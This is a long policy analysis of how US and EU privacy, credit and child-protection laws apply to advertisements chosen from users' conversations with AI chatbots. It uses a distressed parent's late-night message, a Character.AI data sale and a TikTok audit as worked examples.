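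Most of this legislation regulates what a chatbot tells people. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) contrasts it with a wave of lawsuits that use wiretapping law to challenge chatbots' data collection, and warns that a company can follow every disclosure rule and still be sued this way. The wiretapping theory fits a shop whose website lets an outside vendor record customers' chats. It fits ChatGPT less well, because federal wiretapping law generally allows a party to a conversation to record it, and OpenAI can argue that it is a party.

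The federal government has also opposed state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's legislators to oppose a different AI bill. Neither step repealed any state law, and Utah's limits on advertising were still in its code in May.

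### One sentence under five laws

The late-night message opens with "I haven't slept since my husband left", which gives a symptom and its cause. The table applies if the writer lives in the state concerned and sends the message to a general-purpose assistant, and if the company that runs the assistant chooses the advertisements itself.

| Law | "I haven't slept" | "since my husband left" | What the company must do before targeting |
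|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Covered if the company misled users or is likely to cause them substantial injury | The same | Keep its promises and avoid serious harm |
| HIPAA | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Very probably covered, as a symptom | Not covered, unless the system infers something about the writer's health from it | Get specific opt-in consent for the part about health |
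| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Covered only if the assistant counts as a mental health chatbot | The same | If covered, refrain from targeting, even with consent |
| California's CCPA | Covered | Covered | Ensure that the use fits what people reasonably expect |

Washington's law treats the sleeplessness in the sentence as health data, but not the separation. A company could therefore discard the sleeplessness and show the writer an advertisement for a divorce lawyer based on the separation alone. Yet the separation may well be the part that the writer would least like a stranger to know. The law would apply again if the company's software labelled the writer "distressed", because that describes a mental state.

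People outside the company cannot easily see such a label, and this may limit these laws more than their wording does. BetterHelp changed its practices only after reporters had exposed them and the FTC had begun to investigate, and the reporters could discover them because the data was going to Facebook. Healthline's trackers also sent their data out through readers' browsers. When one company holds the conversation and chooses the advertisement, no comparable traffic crosses the open internet. A regulator can demand internal records, but it first needs a reason to suspect the company, and a user who sees a mattress advertisement cannot tell whether a remark about sleep prompted it.

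## A conversation about debt and financial privacy law

The late-night message also includes the question, "Can I keep the house on one salary?" Health privacy law mostly doesn't cover that question, but three federal financial statutes might. Congress wrote them between 1970 and 1999 with banks, lenders and credit bureaus in mind. Whether they apply to an AI assistant depends on what the assistant does and where its information came from.

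Suppose the writer adds that they take home $4,600 a month and pay $2,024 for the mortgage, $1,000 for childcare and $380 for a car loan, which leaves about $1,200 for everything else. They have not mentioned hardship, but any lender would infer it from these figures, and so would a language model.

### When an assistant becomes a financial institution

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to keep customers' information secure and to tell customers how they share it. Customers can opt out before an institution gives their information to unaffiliated companies, with exceptions such as sharing with service providers and some joint marketing. A business counts as a financial institution if it is significantly engaged in financial activities, which include lending, tax preparation, credit counselling and financial advice. A chatbot that occasionally answers mortgage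 questions probably doesn't qualify, just as a newspaper with a money column doesn't.

In May, OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users could link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* report that it added credit scores from the credit bureau Experian in September and began opening the feature on 2 October to the Free and Go plans, the two that carry advertisements. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes help with paying off debt, and "financial memories" that can record a mortgage or a loan from the user's parents. It also states that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser or a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put a client's interests first. That disclaimer doesn't settle whether the act applies, because coverage depends on what a business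 does. There is a strong argument that a company running this service is a financial institution.

The classification would do little to limit advertising, however. The opt-out applies to sharing with other companies, and a bank may use its own records to decide what to sell its customers. OpenAI picks advertisements itself, so it could likewise use what users type to choose which ones to show them.

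A less well-known part of the act's privacy regulation may matter more. When a customer directs a bank to share data with a company, the company may use the data only for the activity the direction covers, even if it is not a financial institution. This could stop OpenAI from using a linked bank balance to choose a loan advertisement. But if users had accepted terms that mentioned personalised advertising, OpenAI could argue that their direction covered this use.

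Users could even have less protection if the assistant's provider counts as a financial institution. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the federal agency that writes most of these rules, warned in a report on state privacy laws that states were exempting financial institutions or financial data from the rights they had created for everything else. California's privacy act, for example, does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The reasonable-expectations test that Healthline failed would then no longer protect that part of the conversation, and the user would instead have a right to opt out of sharing.

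### A label and a credit report

Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports based on them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricts who may obtain these "consumer reports" and for what purposes, and it generally doesn't permit their use for marketing. The main exception is prescreening, in which a lender may ask a bureau for a list of people who meet certain criteria. The lender must make everyone on the list a firm offer of credit, and people can opt out of such lists.

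The FTC has already used this act against the sale of a label much like "in financial distress". In 2012 it settled with Equifax and with companies that had bought and resold Equifax's lists of people who were late on their mortgage payments. According to the FTC, some lists ended up with firms that sold loan modifications and debt relief and were not making firm offers of credit.

If an AI company infers the same label from a chat, the act probably doesn't apply. Information becomes a consumer report only if a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles information on people to supply such reports, communicates it to someone else. The information must also bear on something like the person's creditworthiness or way of life, and it must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or something similar.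 The label "cannot afford the house" clearly bears on creditworthiness. But a company that chooses advertisements itself doesn't communicate the label to anyone or decide anyone's application. If it sold lenders a list of users with this label for screening applicants, the label would probably be a consumer report.

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to close part of this gap. Under its proposal, a reporting agency would have counted as supplying a report whenever it helped an advertiser profit from the information, even if the advertiser never saw it. The rule might still not have covered an AI company, if the company was not a reporting agency. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

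The label's legal status can therefore depend on its source. Experian gives OpenAI a user's credit report when the user authorizes it, and the act limits how OpenAI may use a report obtained this way. If OpenAI's advertising system learned of three missed card payments from that report, OpenAI would have to show that the user's instructions covered advertising. If the user instead typed "I've missed three card payments", the act would probably impose no limits.

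Congress has restricted a similar use of information about mortgage applicants. When someone applies for a mortgage, the lender checks their credit, and credit bureaus used to sell news of that check to competing lenders, who then called the applicant repeatedly. Under a 2025 amendment, in force since March 2026, a bureau may share this information only for a firm offer of credit, and only with a lender that has the applicant's consent or an existing relationship with them, such as their bank. People who ask an AI assistant about a mortgage usually haven't applied yet and explain far more about why they need one, but the amendment does not cover them.

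### Steering and discouragement

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against people because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive income from public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. The regulation under the act defines marital status to include being separated, so a lender generally may not hold the separation mentioned in the late-night message against the writer.

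The act bans discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction, and regulators have long treated steering as a form of discrimination, though the act does not name it. A lender would be steering if it offered married people a loan at 12% and separated people with the same finances one at 30%. The regulation also forbids creditors to make statements, in advertising or otherwise, that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected characteristic. An ad for "home loans for married couples" would be such a statement. But if the lender never shows its better offer to separated people, they have received no statement that could discourage them.

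The distinction matters for advertising systems that learn from results, because such a system might stop showing good offers to separated people even if nobody chose marital status as a criterion. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to narrow the ban on discouragement and to stop treating unintended unequal effects as discrimination under the act. Under that proposal, a lender would face little legal risk under the act from a system that learned this pattern by itself.

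An AI company could also come under the act. For the bans on discrimination and discouragement, "creditor" includes anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders. It is debatable whether showing an advertisement amounts to a referral, but a plan that OpenAI announced in May with the financial software company Intuit looks much more like one. Under the plan, a user could go from a credit card recommendation to their approval odds and then to an application, all inside ChatGPT.

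Being short of money is not a protected characteristic. A lender that steered everyone in financial difficulty towards expensive loans, regardless of sex or marital status, would not be discriminating on any ground listed in the act, though the practice might well hurt some protected groups more than others.

### The open banking rule

One federal rule dealt with this kind of advertising directly. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act entitles people to the data on their own accounts, and in October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule on how they could share that data with an app. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Unlocking Financial Privacy* (2024), the app would need express informed consent and could use the data only as needed to provide the service the person requested, which excluded targeted advertising and selling the data. ProSight's *Open Banking Took a Big Step Forward* adds that the rule excluded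 cross-selling and that the app would have to renew consent at least once a year.

The rule restricted how data could be used, and consent could not override it, so a budgeting app could not get permission to advertise by adding advertising to the purposes on its consent form. But the rule's text said that targeted advertising was not part of "any other" service, which seems to leave room for a service that people use specifically to find offers. The rule's coverage was also narrower than its purpose might suggest, since it applied to bank accounts and credit cards but not to mortgages or anything a user typed.

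Banks sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule, and the agency's new leadership reopened it in August 2025. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*. The CFPB was running out of money and planned a quick interim replacement, but it returned to a full rewrite after receiving $145 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, has passed, and Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

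By early August the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review but had not published the text (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees in the new rule (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). The advertising ban has not been central to the dispute, so it could survive the rewrite or disappear without attracting much attention.

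DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025) reports that in 2025 the CFPB was considering whether to give access to financial data only to those with a legal duty to act in the consumer's best interest. Such a rule could matter more to assistants than the ban. OpenAI disclaims that duty, so it would have to either accept it or do without the right of access. Accepting it would bring OpenAI close to the loyalty that Solove wants from companies relying on murky consent.

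### Linked accounts and advertisements

The feature therefore reached users who see advertisements at a time when the CFPB could not enforce the ban. According to the privacy policy text quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, OpenAI may use Free and Go users' personal data to personalise advertisements, subject to their settings. OpenAI's help pages on Finances and on advertising do not state whether this data includes linked accounts, credit reports or financial memories. OpenAI describes financial memories as "used specifically to inform financial conversations". This wording suggests that they are kept separate from advertising but does not guarantee it.

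Even if OpenAI keeps the raw data separate, some of it could reach the advertising system through ChatGPT's answers, as remembered facts can. If the writer links their accounts and asks about the house, the reply may well mention their balance and mortgage payment, and disconnecting the accounts later does not remove those figures from the chat. A Temporary Chat has no advertisements, but it cannot use linked accounts either.

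### Why debt belongs among the sensitive facts

Most lists of sensitive data, including the GDPR's special categories and Meta's list of seven topics, leave out debt. Some American states, including California and New Jersey, count financial information as sensitive, but mainly account numbers combined with the codes needed to access the accounts. Those are the details a thief would need to empty the writer's account, but a lender could profit from the writer's situation knowing only that the account is nearly empty.

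There are reasons to leave debt out. It is common and often temporary, lenders have to know about it to lend responsibly, and it doesn't usually provoke the kind of hatred that religion or sexual orientation can. But a debt label can harm someone even if the seller isn't prejudiced. Anyone who can borrow at 12% will ignore an offer at 35.9%, so a seller of very expensive credit has to find people who can't get the lower rate or are too worried to compare offers. The seller can use a label such as "cannot afford the house" to find them.

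In 2013 the staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reported that data brokers were selling lists of consumers under names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The brokers had to estimate hardship from information such as addresses and purchases. An assistant can learn about it directly from the person, often with the reason and the date the money will run out.

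Not all financial information is sensitive. Someone who mentions saving for a holiday reveals something about their finances, but a travel company can do little harm with it. The facts that deserve protection are serious hardship and a lack of alternatives, even when a system infers them from ordinary figures.

### The lenders that OpenAI admits

OpenAI recognises hardship better than most of those lists do. As well as keeping advertisements out of conversations about serious financial hardship or unstable housing, OpenAI bans advertisements for debt settlement, debt assistance, credit repair and alternative investments such as bullion. In the United States it may approve, case by case, advertisers that offer:

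- credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, and car loans or leases
- deposit accounts, payment services and insurance
- investment services, financial planning and credit monitoring.

The ban on debt settlement ads makes sense because settlement firms often tell clients to stop paying their creditors during negotiations, which can lead to lawsuits and ruined credit. But "debt assistance" could also cover non-profit credit counsellors, who might help someone in difficulty. Meanwhile, the policy sets no maximum interest rate for personal loans. OpenAI may refuse the worst lenders when it reviews them, but neither advertisers nor users can tell from the policy where the limit is.

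The placement rule might not cover the writer's budget. If the writer opens a new chat and enters only the income and the bills, the chat doesn't disclose hardship unless the system infers it from the figures. Without that inference, an approved lender's advertisement could appear under the answer.

### Letting cheaper refinancing through

A ban on using financial difficulty to choose advertisements would also have drawbacks. People who are struggling can gain the most from a cheaper loan, and those who don't know that one exists will keep paying the old rate. Lenders that already have customers on expensive terms would benefit if competitors could not find those customers. On this view, a rule that hides offers from people for their own good limits their choices when they most need them.

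The argument is right about some offers. Suppose the writer owes $280,000 on the mortgage at 7.25% with 25 years left, and four lenders want to advertise. Ignoring fees, their offers would change the writer's payments as follows.

| Offer | Monthly payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refinance at 6% over 25 years | Down $220 | About $66,000 less over the life of the mortgage |
| Refinance at 7.25% over 30 years | Down $114 | About $80,000 more over the life of the mortgage |
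| Borrow $10,000 at 12% over five years | Up $222 | About $13,300 to repay |
| Borrow $10,000 at 35.9% over five years | Up $361 | About $21,600 to repay |

All four offers are relevant to someone trying to keep a house on one salary, and all fall into categories that OpenAI may approve. A price cap would not separate them either. In 2016 Google stopped accepting US advertisements for personal loans with an annual rate of 36% or more, a rule that would exclude many payday lenders but not the last offer in the table.

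An auction may also favour the worse loan. Suppose one click in a hundred leads to a loan, and the lender charging 12% earns $300 from each loan while the one charging 35.9% earns $2,000. The first can afford to bid up to $3 a click and the second up to $20. If the system rates the two ads as equally relevant, the more expensive loan wins. The benefit to people in difficulty depends on how the company ranks loan offers as well as whether it allows them.

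Existing law contains the parts of a better rule. The open banking rule would have tied the use of data to a service the person had requested. Prescreening rules require a firm offer, which would help prevent exaggerated approval odds. In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma, an Intuit company, of telling people they were "pre-approved" for offers when almost a third of those who applied were refused, and the company agreed to pay $3 million. Federal mortgage rules also forbid brokers from steering a borrower to a loan because it pays them more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest.

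Together, these would bar an advertising system from looking for hardship or acting on it unprompted. If the writer asked to see refinancing offers, the system could use only the figures needed for that request. Lenders would have to honor the terms they offered, and the company could charge them a flat fee but could not rank them by what they paid. The 6% refinancing would come first, and the loan at 35.9% would not appear, because the writer had not asked for a personal loan.

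People who did not know to ask would see no offers, but the assistant could still explain in its ordinary answer that refinancing exists and when it saves money. The greater danger is that a company earning fees from lenders would have its assistant keep suggesting that users ask for offers. The rule would also need to define "first." Ranking by total cost would correctly put the 30-year refinancing below the 25-year one, but a user who did not qualify for the 6% rate might sensibly pay $80,000 more over three decades to keep the house this year.

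## Children and teenagers who talk to assistants

The parent's late-night message ends by asking what to tell a ten-year-old. The child might also ask an assistant on the family tablet, "My dad moved out. Is it because of me?" American law treats the two messages very differently, although both are about the same family and may reach the same company.

The non-profit Common Sense Media found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used chatbots, according to Pedro (2026) in *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens*. *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

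### What COPPA requires

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. The FTC enforces it through a rule it amended in April 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* imposes duties on a service that is "directed to children" or whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. A storytelling assistant with a cartoon owl would probably count as directed to children. ChatGPT probably would not, so OpenAI's duties begin when it knows that a particular user is under 13. The FTC doesn't require general-audience services to investigate their users' ages.

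A company covered by the rule must notify a parent and get "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. To verify consent, the company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is the parent, for example through a card payment, a video call or an identity document. Parents can later review what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further use, though the company may then stop serving the child.

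The 2025 amendments require separate consent for disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (Federal Register, 2025) that disclosures for advertising, in exchange for payment or to train AI are not integral. The amendments also tightened the limits on retention. A company may keep a child's information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. For example, it could not keep a child's remark about their father just because the remark might be useful later. The company must also publish a retention policy with a timeframe for deletion.

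The separate consent requirement, like the BetterHelp order, does not cover a company that chooses the advertisements itself. Such a company still needs a parent's permission to use a child's chat, but the rule does not clearly stop it from asking for that permission in the same request as permission for the child to use the assistant.

### Advertising chosen from a child's own words

COPPA is more lenient towards contextual advertising than towards profile targeting. Without asking a parent, a company may collect a persistent identifier, such as the number in a cookie, to support its "internal operations". These include showing contextual advertisements and limiting how often each one appears, but not behavioural advertising or building a profile. The leniency makes sense for a web page, because a company can match a museum's advertisement to an article about dinosaurs without any information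 about the child reading it.

In 2024 the FTC asked whether it should change this treatment now that contextual advertising had become more sophisticated. The Center for Digital Democracy (2024) and other children's advocates wanted the FTC to define contextual advertising and remove it from the exception. Critics argued that it increasingly relied on inferences, AI and data about individual users, and so resembled targeted advertising. Many respondents defended the exception, saying that contextual advertising pays for free children's content, that a consent requirement would hurt small companies most, and that matching advertisements to content helps keep unsuitable ones away from children. The FTC left the exception unchanged, but now requires companies to disclose how they use the identifiers.

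Matching an advertisement to something a child has confided is not comparable to matching one to an article on a web page, because the child wrote the text. To put an advertisement for a comforting toy under "Is it because of me?", the system has to interpret a fact about that particular child. Storing no profile protects the child from later uses of the fact, but the system has still used it to choose the advertisement.

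The rule's text is stricter here than the FTC's general position suggests. The exception applies only if the company collects an identifier "and no other personal information". Personal information includes anything about the child or the child's parents that the company collects from the child and combines with an identifier. If a child tells an assistant "My dad moved out" and the company stores that under an account number, it is personal information, so the company would have to ask a parent before collecting it.

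But the rules are lenient again once a parent has agreed. A contractor that only supports a service's internal operations does not count as a third party, and those operations include contextual advertising. The company could therefore apparently send the child's message, without the separate consent, to an outside firm that used it only to choose an advertisement.

Some respondents proposed a better boundary, which would limit the exception to contextual advertising that does not vary with personal information about the child. The storytelling app could then advertise picture books to all its users, but could not pick a book about divorce for the child whose father had left. The app would lose some revenue but keep the advertisements most like the museum's.

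### What a parent says about a child

COPPA regulates information that companies collect *from* children. Commenting on the FTC's 2024 proposed amendments, a consumer group asked the agency to state that inferences about a child count as personal information. In its 2025 final rule, the FTC agreed that some inferences are sensitive but said the statute cannot cover inferences drawn from sources other than the child.

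The late-night message comes from an adult, so COPPA doesn't protect anything in it. If a system labels the writer "parent of an anxious ten-year-old", a company selling sleep remedies for children can target that label without owing the child any duty under COPPA. When a child is typing, the rule also protects information about the parents. It would cover the fact that the father has moved out if the child told the cartoon owl, but not if the other parent told ChatGPT.

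COPPA's method of requiring parental consent would not work well when a parent writes to an assistant about a child. Parents have to be able to ask about their children, and they have already given whatever permission a parent can give. A rule that lets the assistant use what the parent says about the child to answer the question, but bars the company from using it to choose advertisements, fits better.

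### Teenagers and the Character.AI auction

COPPA's protection ends at 13, around the age when many young people start to have questions they would rather not ask their parents. If the limit were raised to 18, a 15-year-old who wanted to ask about contraception or a violent father would first need a parent's permission, and the parent could then demand to see what the teenager had written. Teenagers need limits on how companies use what they write more than they need a parent to approve the conversation.

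Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and scheduled an auction for 1 December. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the planned sale included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as well as the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes what one such character told testers from two consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

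What a chatbot character says cannot bind the company, but a 14-year-old might not know that. The company's written policy was also unclear. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some users' chats. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that by the end of November the court had ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any deal, and an anonymous bidder had offered $10 million. The bid, which included the platform, came to less than 50 cents per American account.

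COPPA's retention limit would have left Character.AI with less data to sell, but it presumably did not apply to most of the minors' accounts, because the company's minimum age in the United States was 13. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025. It evidently kept some of minors' earlier chats.

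### State laws

Several states protect teenagers as well as younger children. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act forbids targeted advertising to anyone whom a company knows, or should know, to be under 18, even with consent. But Maryland, like most states with such laws, defines targeted advertising as advertising based on what people do across unaffiliated websites and apps, and excludes advertising based on activity within a company's own services. Maryland's ban would therefore stop a shoe shop from targeting a 16-year-old based on browsing across other companies' sites, but would not by itself stop an AI company from choosing advertisements based on that 16-year-old's chats with its assistant. California's privacy act has a similar gap. It requires opt-in consent before a company sells the data of someone under 16 or shares it for advertising across different businesses, but a company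 that uses chats with its own assistant to choose the advertisements it shows there does neither.

New York's Child Data Protection Act comes closer to addressing the problem. If a company knows that a user is between 13 and 17, it may process their data only where this is strictly necessary for certain purposes, or with the teenager's informed consent. The purposes include providing what the teenager asked for and running internal operations, but the act excludes advertising from those operations. A company could process a 15-year-old's question about panic attacks to answer it, but to use the question for advertising, it would have to ask separately and make clear that the teenager could refuse and still use the service. These are most of the conditions for meaningful consent from an adult, but here a 15-year-old would be deciding, possibly during a panic attack.

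Maryland has a strict ban with a narrow definition, while New York has a broad definition that consent can override. For an assistant that chooses its own advertisements, the law should combine Maryland's strict ban with New York's broad definition.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates the conversation itself but does not restrict the use of chats for advertising. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. Washington and Oregon followed in 2026 with companion chatbot laws that also focus on what the chatbot tells people.

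More laws may follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August. Ambrose argues that many of them copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A ban on using minors' chats to choose advertisements would be a narrow safeguard of this kind, since children could still use the assistants. However, companies would have to work out which users are minors, which is also a difficulty with the bills Ambrose criticises.

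### The FTC's questions about companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who treat chatbots as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they use or share personal information from conversations, and how they enforce their age limits. The answers could show whether any of the companies uses minors' chats to choose advertisements, which outsiders can't easily find out.

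The inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and the FTC does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026. A similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the FTC's orders in December 2020 to its report in September 2024. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a separate investigation.

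### The EU's ban and a test of it on TikTok

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing users advertisements based on profiling when the platforms are aware "with reasonable certainty" that those users are under 18. The ban applies even if the user consents. Other parts of the DSA determine whether an assistant counts as an online platform.

EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, health or economic situation. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) argue that using data people have volunteered can be profiling, because the definition depends on what a company does with data, however it got them. Some scholars disagree. On the paper's reading, a system that infers from a single message that a 15-year-old is anxious, and picks an advertisement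 to match, is profiling even if it uses no earlier chats. The EU's ban would then cover some of the current-chat targeting that COPPA treats leniently.

Solarova and colleagues also tested whether TikTok obeys the ban. In December 2025 they ran four pairs of automated accounts in Germany. In each pair, one account posed as a minor aged 16 or 17 and the other as an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest. The accounts spent a day establishing the interest by searching for it and liking and saving matching videos. They then watched their feeds for an hour a day over ten days, skipping videos that did not match. The researchers dropped the pair interested in politics because their software classified that pair's videos poorly. The other six accounts saw 7,095 videos, and an AI model judged 1,346 of these to be commercial. On a sample of 113 videos, two of the researchers agreed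 with the model's classification about 90% of the time.

The model separated formal advertisements, which companies pay TikTok to show, from other commercial videos, such as an influencer's paid praise for a mascara. The researchers measured profiling by comparing accounts:

profiling effect = share of an account's advertisements that match its interest − share on that same topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests

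For example, of the 148 other commercial videos shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 (91.9%) were about beauty. For the two other minors, 5 of 89 (5.6%) were about beauty. The profiling effect is the difference between these shares, 86.3 percentage points.

| Account | Formal advertisements (matching) | Profiling effect | Other commercial videos (matching) | Profiling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
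| Beauty, 16 | 21 (1) | −23.8 | 148 (136) | +86.3 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 (2) | +16.4 | 240 (154) | +60.5 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | – | 45 (40) | +83.7 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 (58) | +10.4 | 233 (214) | +67.2 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 (3) | +33.3 | 44 (41) | +93.2 |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 (49) | +14.4 | 93 (82) | +87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with Article 28(2). The best evidence is that the minors saw 28 formal advertisements and the adults 515, although in the beauty pair the minor saw more than the adult. It is harder to tell whether TikTok profiled the minors when it chose those 28. The gaming account's three matches out of seven are statistically significant, but the researchers reasonably set them aside as too few to rely on. So few advertisements also can't rule out profiling.

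Their second conclusion is that TikTok profiles minors heavily when it shows them other commercial videos, nearly all of which carried no label. The effects are very large, but they may not reflect a decision to target promotions. The accounts liked and saved every video on their topic, and TikTok showed them more of the same. An influencer's unlabelled promotion for mascara would arrive along with ordinary make-up videos. The study compares accounts with different interests, not promotions with ordinary videos in the same feed, so it cannot separate deliberate targeting of promotions from ordinary recommendation. Either way, most of the promotions the 16-year-old sees match her interest, and almost none are labelled.

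These videos escape the ban because the DSA counts content as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. Solarova and colleagues want the EU to define advertisements by their commercial purpose instead. Their proposal matters for assistants that earn money from something other than paid promotion. If an agent such as Meta's Muse recommends a product in an ordinary answer and Meta takes a fee when the user buys it, Meta could argue that nobody paid it to promote anything.

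TikTok knew the accounts' ages only from the dates of birth the researchers entered, so the audit shows how TikTok treats teenagers who give their real age. A 15-year-old who registered as 20 would presumably get an adult's feed, with hundreds of formal advertisements in ten days.

### Guessing age from the conversation

OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. To identify them, it uses the age users give and, where available, a prediction model. According to OpenAI, the model considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and "the general topics a person discusses".

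Protecting teenagers' confidences from advertising therefore requires software to analyse what they talk about. Mentions of homework may reveal a user's age, but so may a first break-up or a quarrel about a curfew. Under contextual integrity, the age check is a new flow of information that needs its own justification. It is easier to justify than advertising because it serves the user, but only as long as the company uses the result for nothing else. An estimate that someone is "probably 19" would also interest advertisers. Solarova and colleagues cite European guidance that warns companies not to use data collected for age checks to profile minors beyond what is strictly necessary.

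The model will also make mistakes. OpenAI's description of the model for users gives no error rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and that the model recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Then 10,000 minors see advertisements and 45,000 adults do not, so a third of the accounts it flags belong to adults. If OpenAI made the model more cautious, and it caught 97% of minors but wrongly flagged 15% of adults, only 3,000 minors would see advertisements, but 135,000 adults would not.

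For advertising alone, mistaking a teenager for an adult does much more harm than the reverse. If the model mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the system can choose advertisements from that teenager's conversations under the rules for adults. The teenagers it misclassifies may also be those with the most adult troubles, such as a girl who looks after a sick mother and asks about overdue bills at two in the morning. An adult mistaken for a teenager stops seeing advertisements, and OpenAI loses the revenue.

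However, according to Pedro, OpenAI also applies a set of restrictions called ChatGPT for Teens to accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. A wrongly flagged adult may lose features and have to show an identity document or a photograph of their face to get them back. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying the restrictions, but not about removing advertisements. OpenAI could use two thresholds, removing advertisements when it has a modest suspicion that a user is a minor and applying the other restrictions only when it is more confident. Showing advertisements to fewer users would cost OpenAI money, which gives it a reason to prefer a single threshold.

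Outsiders could test the promise by opening accounts with adult birth dates, writing as 15-year-olds do, and counting the advertisements. Testing is worthwhile because other protections for teenagers have failed. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a watchdog group found such failures in October, and *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) adds that ChatGPT was slow to alert parents to unsafe conversations.

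Even an accurate model would miss some children, because it classifies accounts rather than whoever is typing. If a ten-year-old uses a parent's account on the family tablet, the model will probably classify the user as an adult. OpenAI also shows advertisements to people who have not logged in, and promises only that these are suitable for all audiences. That promise limits what an advertisement may contain, but the system can still choose it based on what a child has just typed.

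A company could avoid most of the guesswork about whether a child is involved by not using anyone's intimate conversations to choose advertisements. This rule would protect a 15-year-old who claims to be 20, a child using the family tablet and a child whom a parent describes, without the company having to estimate anyone's age. Adults who like relevant advertisements would see fewer of them, even when their conversations don't involve a child.

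## Advertising in chatbots under European Union law

OpenAI has moved partway towards such a rule in most of Europe, for users of every age. On 24 August 2026 it began showing advertisements in 31 European countries, but so far it has not used anyone's past chats there to choose them. The most likely reason is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and a stronger justification when the data concern health or a few other subjects.

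### OpenAI's European terms

OpenAI told marketers in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that they could reach people "while they are actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions". Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on the day of the launch, describes three options for users who don't pay for Plus or Pro.

| Option | Data that OpenAI lists | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Account information, chats (past ones included), reactions to earlier ads, device information, information from advertisers | Consent |
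| Generic ads | The context of the current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
| No ads, with lower usage limits | None for choosing ads | None needed |

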